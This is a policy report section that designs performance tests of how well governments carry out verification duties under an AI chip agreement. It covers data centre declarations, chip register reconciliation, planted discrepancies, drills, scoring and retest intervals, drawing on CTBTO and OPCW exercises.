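Sharp thresholds get attention, as the watch list shows, but they also give governments more reason to seek small changes in their scores. Less than a point was enough to move a country seven places and cause a row with the World Bank's leadership, so a point that decided access to AI chips would attract far more pressure. Thresholds are therefore safest where the people who set the scores do not sell advice, raise money from the states they rate or answer to anyone who does either.

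Publishing scores puts more pressure on governments to improve whatever the rater counts. Ratings of trafficking and business regulation counted mostly laws, so governments changed their laws. Confidential reviews like the IAEA's lack that pressure but allow more candour, which is useful when the aim is to direct help.

Donors can also change what they pay for. Pritchett and colleagues favour Cash on Delivery, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays only after a third party has verified the result. A ministry would then gain nothing from opening an office that did no work. However, a government without money may be unable to start, and officials can distort a badly chosen target just as they distort an index. For example, paying for each inspection of a data centre would probably lead inspectors to carry out many short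 inspections.

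## How an assessment built around verification duties would work

Governments can satisfy most ratings with documents. A better assessment for an AI agreement would have officials carry out verification duties and would measure the results. The design below is this report's own illustration, based on evidence about existing instruments. Its figures are invented unless a source is named.

Assessors would choose tests to suit the state's role. A state that hosts large data centres would take all of them, while a trading hub would mainly take those on customs records and tracing shipments. The assessors should determine the role themselves, using suppliers' export records and satellite images, because a government that wanted an easy assessment could claim to have little to declare.

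Five tests can cover the eight verification duties.

| Test | Duties it covers | What assessors record |
|---|---|---|
| Trial declaration of data centres | Locate data centres; compel operators to report | Share of separately found sites on the state's list; response to a late filing |
| Reconciliation of chip records | Keep an inventory; record imports, exports and disposals | Chips missing from the site and chips missing from the register |
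| Planted discrepancy | Investigate discrepancies | Hours until officials notice, acknowledge and explain it |
| Timed incident report | Report incidents promptly | Hours lost at each step |
| Practice inspection | Admit inspectors; protect confidential information | Hours from request to entry; who opened a dummy secret file |

### Declarations and chip records

In the trial declaration, a state has 30 days to list every computing cluster above the agreed size. Assessors compile their own list without seeing the state's. Suppose the state lists 40 sites and the assessors find 25, of which 20 are also on the state's list. The state has found 80 per cent of the sites the assessors know about. If that share holds for the whole country, there are about 40 / 0.8 = 50 sites. Ten would be missing from the declaration, including five that neither search found.

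Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. With only 25 sites to compare, the state's true share could plausibly be from 60 to 90 per cent. The estimate of 50 sites is also probably too low, because if one search misses a well-hidden site, the other is more likely to miss it too. Assessors could also test the regulator by asking one operator to file a report late and checking whether anyone follows up.

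The next test checks the chip register. Suppose a state held 20,000 AI chips at the start of the year, and then imported 5,000, exported 1,200 and scrapped 300:

20,000 + 5,000 − 1,200 − 300 = 23,500 chips expected

A count finds 23,180 chips, so 320 are unaccounted for, or 1.4 per cent of the expected stock. A random check would probably reveal that some chips were missing, but a full count is needed to establish how many.

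A capable authority would first use the chips' serial numbers to list the 320 missing ones and where each was last recorded. It might find that 140 are at the manufacturer for repair, 96 belong to a delivery that customs entered twice, and 60 moved to another registered site without notice. That leaves 24, enough to fill three typical servers. The authority would tell the international body about these before it knew what had happened to them, visit their last known site, question the staff and obtain the carrier's records. It would also fix the customs procedure that allowed the double entry. A weak authority would change the register to match the count without investigating further, so assessors should look for unexplained adjustments.

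If the chips were H100s, all 320 together would take about 37 days to complete a training run that the MIRI draft treaty bans, and the last 24 alone would take about 16 months.

The totals can also agree when chips are missing. If 320 registered chips had disappeared and the operator had installed 320 unregistered ones, the count would be exactly 23,500. Assessors therefore have to check that every registered serial number belongs to an installed chip and that every installed chip's serial number is in the register.

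Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because imprecise instruments cannot explain a gap in the count. But they are harder to control in other ways, because someone could borrow 320 chips after one count, train a model and return them before the next, and the accounts would balance. Returned plutonium has not been used up in a weapon, whereas a model trained on borrowed chips still exists after the chips are returned. Inspectors therefore need activity logs as well as counts.

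Harack and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress may drastically increase what developers can do with a given amount of computing power, so a gap of 24 chips that is harmless this year might not be in three years. Remote location checks could reduce the need for visits, but MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's private key and use it to fake the chip's location.

### Planted problems and practice inspections

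Assessors could plant a discrepancy by arranging for a chip seller's records to show 64 more chips than the state's register. They would then time how long officials took to notice the difference and explain it. One senior official would have to know about the test, so that the police did not raid an innocent company.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) did something similar on a large scale in Jordan in 2014, as Mackby (2015) describes in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* Experts from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, wrote a scenario about a suspected nuclear test, which only a control team knew. They set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some samples before laboratory analysis. Forty inspectors had 30 days to search 1,000 square kilometres.

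About 25 people played the government of Maridia, the country under suspicion. They blamed an earthquake and a factory that made medical isotopes. When the inspectors wanted to bring in heavy drilling equipment, the Maridians said permission would usually take three weeks, and they delayed it for a few days. They also threatened to bar the team from a site after the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand. The inspectors still narrowed 29 areas of interest to two, and at one of them they found gases that pointed to a nuclear explosion.

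The exercise also exposed faults. Some inspectors missed obvious clues, and the team underestimated travel times and took too few samples. A camera and some radiation detectors failed, and experts said that staff should probably have operated the equipment more often while it was stored in Vienna. A review of documents would have shown that the organisation owned the right equipment and had trained people to use it. In a preliminary verdict, the head of the evaluation team called the exercise successful and an improvement on the 2008 one in Kazakhstan, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*.

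A third exercise ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026 with about 250 experts, including external evaluators (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The exercise ended too recently for the CTBTO to have published an evaluation.

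These exercises test the inspectors, while actors play the state. Jordan's success as a host is little evidence that its own officials could investigate a discrepancy. In an AI assessment, the assessors would plant a discrepancy and the state's staff would look for it.

To test the timed incident report, a cloud company could agree to tell the regulator, as a drill, that someone had copied a valuable model, and to do so at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Assessors would record when an official answered, when someone with authority to act was told, and when the international body received the report. These separate times would show where any delay occurred, which the three-month gap in Australia's Medicare case does not. WHO already includes voluntary simulation exercises in its monitoring of the health regulations, and its Western Pacific office regularly tests whether national contact points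 respond. Such a drill is cheap, but it cannot show whether a company would report a real theft that embarrassed it.

In a practice inspection, assessors would pick a site at random, telephone to ask for access, and time the response against the 24-hour limit. Once inside, they would give the host a dummy secret file, and an auditor would later check who had opened it.

Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that many governments would fall short of their duties before inspectors even arrived. The convention lets a member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member has done so since the convention took effect in 1997, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still counts how many of the 193 members have made the arrangements that the convention requires. These counts come from its *Update on the Technical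 Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) and the 2022 edition.

| Arrangement | Members, May 2022 | Members, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 135 | 144 |
| Points of entry designated | 138 | 142 |
| Permanent clearance number for inspectors' aircraft | 33 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies provided, or a way to obtain them | 82 | 86 |

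Naming an airport costs almost nothing, yet 51 members had not designated a point of entry after 28 years. At the pace of the last three years, they would finish in about 2063. Lack of money or skill probably doesn't explain most of these delays. More plausibly, officials have put off a task whose result they have never had to use. The figures may also overstate readiness, since the 144 members with visa arrangements include some that have only promised to issue visas. A practice inspection would show whether they would keep that promise.

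At least eight countries, including Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, have held trial challenge inspections on their own territory. These trials are closer to what an AI agreement needs because they test the host. The British trials, summarised by Tucker (2002) in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, suggested that a host can give some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully. Hosts also learned to look up an answer instead of guessing. Inspectors suspected that hosts who seemed too helpful were steering them.

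Tucker notes that all the trials used teams of about ten people, while a large military or industrial site could need far more. He and other experts discussed a fictional case in which 30 inspectors had to reach a country served by two airlines, each with room for only ten of them per flight.

### Averages and minimums

Assessors would report the result for each duty separately, with the date and the evidence, and would not calculate a total. If the parties wanted a single pass or fail, an average would be a bad way to get it, because high scores on some duties could offset a failing score on another.

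| | Duty 1 | Duty 2 | Duty 3 | Duty 4 | Duty 5 | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| State Y | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

State X has the higher average, although it cannot perform one of the duties. If that duty is admitting inspectors, nobody can confirm State X's excellent records. With a minimum score of 60 on every duty, State Y would pass and State X would fail, which is the right result if each duty is necessary.

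The objection to minimums is that one bad measurement can make a capable state fail. An inspector's flight may be late, or the one official who knows the register may be ill. Suppose State Y's true score is 70 on every duty, but each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 8 points. State Y would score below 60 on any given test about 11 per cent of the time, and would fail at least one of the five with a probability of 1 − 0.894⁵, or 43 per cent. Its average over the five tests would fall below 60 only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

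A second attempt removes most of this problem. If a state fails a duty only after scoring below the pass mark twice, State Y's chance of failing overall drops to about 5 per cent. But weak states also get a second chance. A state that deserves only 50 on a duty would pass a single test about 11 per cent of the time, but at least one of two about 20 per cent of the time. The parties would have to decide whether they worried more about failing a capable state or passing a weak one. For a state with 100,000 chips, they should probably accept more false alarms than for a state with 100.

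This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. They would not be if the same assessors used the same faulty list of sites twice, so a different team should carry out the second test at another site.

### Assessors, money, publication and appeals

The international body could supply a core team and add outside experts, as the IAEA does for its reviews of nuclear accounting. The team's mix of nationalities would matter, because a team drawn mostly from the United States and its allies would have trouble persuading China that a bad result was fair. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, Sellström, a former UN inspector in both countries, lists distrust among non-Western states and deficiencies in inspector training among the problems he saw. The CTBTO set a better model when it used Chinese, Russian and American experts to write one scenario.

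Finding enough assessors could be difficult. Between 2004 and 2021, a little more than 50 IAEA staff and outside experts took part in the agency's reviews. Testing 60 states a year under an AI agreement, with six assessors spending two weeks on each, would take 720 person-weeks annually. That is the work of about 16 full-time assessors, not counting the time needed to prepare tests and write reports.

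The exercise in Jordan cost about $20 million. The CTBTO paid half, and the European Union and ten countries contributed the rest in money or in kind. Tests of a single state could be much smaller but would still need funding. The states under assessment shouldn't pay the assessors directly, because that would give the assessors a reason to please them. A charge per registered chip would reward governments for leaving chips off the register. A common budget, with larger contributions from richer members, would avoid both problems.

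All members should see each state's result for each duty, since they depend on one another's work. They don't need the addresses of data centres or the logs behind the result. Publishing a failure immediately could help smugglers, who would learn which customs service couldn't trace a shipment. The international body could tell members at once and the public after 90 days, which would give the state time to correct the fault and a reason to do so quickly.

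A state that disagreed with its assessment could correct factual errors in a draft and then ask a separate panel to review the assessors' time records and documents. The panel could order a new test but could not negotiate a better result. Meanwhile, the original finding would stand, with a note that the state disputed it. Other members should also be able to appeal against a favourable result.

### How often to retest

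METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The table applies that doubling rate to several possible intervals between tests.

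| Time between tests | Existing practice | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Roughly the average for OPCW laboratory tests | 3 times |
| 1 year | | 10 times |
| 2 to 4 years | Typical IAEA follow-up review | 100 to 10,000 times |
| 12 years | Gap between the exercises in Jordan and Namibia | About a trillion times |

The last figure is mainly a reason not to extrapolate the trend for twelve years. The table also isn't a timetable for testing every duty, because some skills, such as a customs officer's, don't halve every 3.6 months. METR's estimate matters most for duties where AI changes the task. For example, a secure register may become easy to break into within months, and a model that wasn't worth stealing last year may have a much more dangerous successor.

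Different duties need to be tested at different intervals. The international body could test incident reporting and the security of the register every six months, because both tests require few resources and the threats change quickly. It could reconcile chip records every 90 days, when the MIRI draft already requires an update, and hold a practice inspection and a trial declaration once a year. It needs to reassess legal powers only when the law or the agreement changes.

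Some events should trigger an early test, such as a large chip delivery, a lower reporting threshold or the departure of key staff. The OPCW normally limits its inspectors to seven years in the job and reports that this makes it harder to keep the necessary skills and experience. A ministry with only three chip specialists could lose all its chip expertise within a few months.

The OPCW's network of approved laboratories is the best precedent for frequent retesting. The organisation relies on these laboratories to analyse samples and updates the list after each round of proficiency tests, so approval depends on recent work. It issued its evaluation of the 58th official environmental test in March 2026. However, a laboratory's analysis of a sample is much simpler to test than a government.

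### Rehearsal, intent and exclusion

Governments would rehearse for these tests. Much of that would be welcome, since an office that practises answering urgent calls should get better at it. But a state might also prepare one model data centre with excellent escorts while the others keep no records. Assessors can make this harder by choosing sites at random, keeping dates unannounced, and changing the problem each time, because officials who have prepared for missing chips may not notice a false import certificate. A rich state could still keep a special team for tests, so assessors should sometimes insist on working with whoever is on duty.

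A more serious objection is that a capable state may cheat. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, chemical weapons experts who had worked for it gave information about a location with undeclared items, some of which could be declarable as chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2026). People in the old government evidently knew things that its declarations left out, and training in how to fill in the forms would not have changed that. Performance tests could even help a state cheat by showing it which discrepancies assessors look for. Members would still need inspections and intelligence.

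If a state fails the assessment, the agreement could keep its duties the same and send it more outside inspectors, so that governments have no reason to fail on purpose.

Making the tests a condition of entry could also exclude the states whose participation matters most. A country with weak customs and a busy port might fail the tests, but other members especially want chip records from such a country. The United States or China might refuse to take the tests, and an agreement without those countries would leave out the leading AI developers.

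Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect can delay inspections for decades, as has happened with the nuclear-test-ban treaty. That treaty needs 44 named countries to ratify it, and 30 years after its adoption some still have not. Its inspectors can practise in Jordan and Namibia, but no member can yet request a real inspection.

The alternative is to admit states first and help them afterwards. Cuba ratified the test-ban treaty in 2021 and has since set up a national data centre and connected the treaty's monitoring data to its early warning systems, according to *Understanding Non-Annex 2 Ratification Pathways* (Alahdal, Almaari and colleagues, 2026). The Gambia took 19 years to ratify after signing, partly because it had little technical expertise, and an entry test might have kept it out even longer. The CTBTO helped establish two more national data centres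 in 2025 (CTBTO, 2026). The OPCW also trains officials to prepare declarations and escort inspectors (OPCW, 2022).

These cases show that states can build capacity after joining an agreement, but the duties involved were fairly light. The OPCW's count of missing airports and radio frequencies is counterevidence, since many states left even simple tasks undone after joining. Help given after a state joins needs a deadline and some consequence for missing it.

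An AI agreement could separate membership from access to chips. It would admit any state that accepted the rules and inspections, but cap a new member's imports at, say, 500 chips until it passed the tests for its role. Meanwhile, exporters and the international body would keep the state's chip register. The cap would rise as the state passed the tests, so that the number of chips in the country would not outgrow its ability to account for them. An import cap would not work for a state that already had a large stock of chips or made its own. Such a state would need outside inspectors from the first day, however capable its own officials were.
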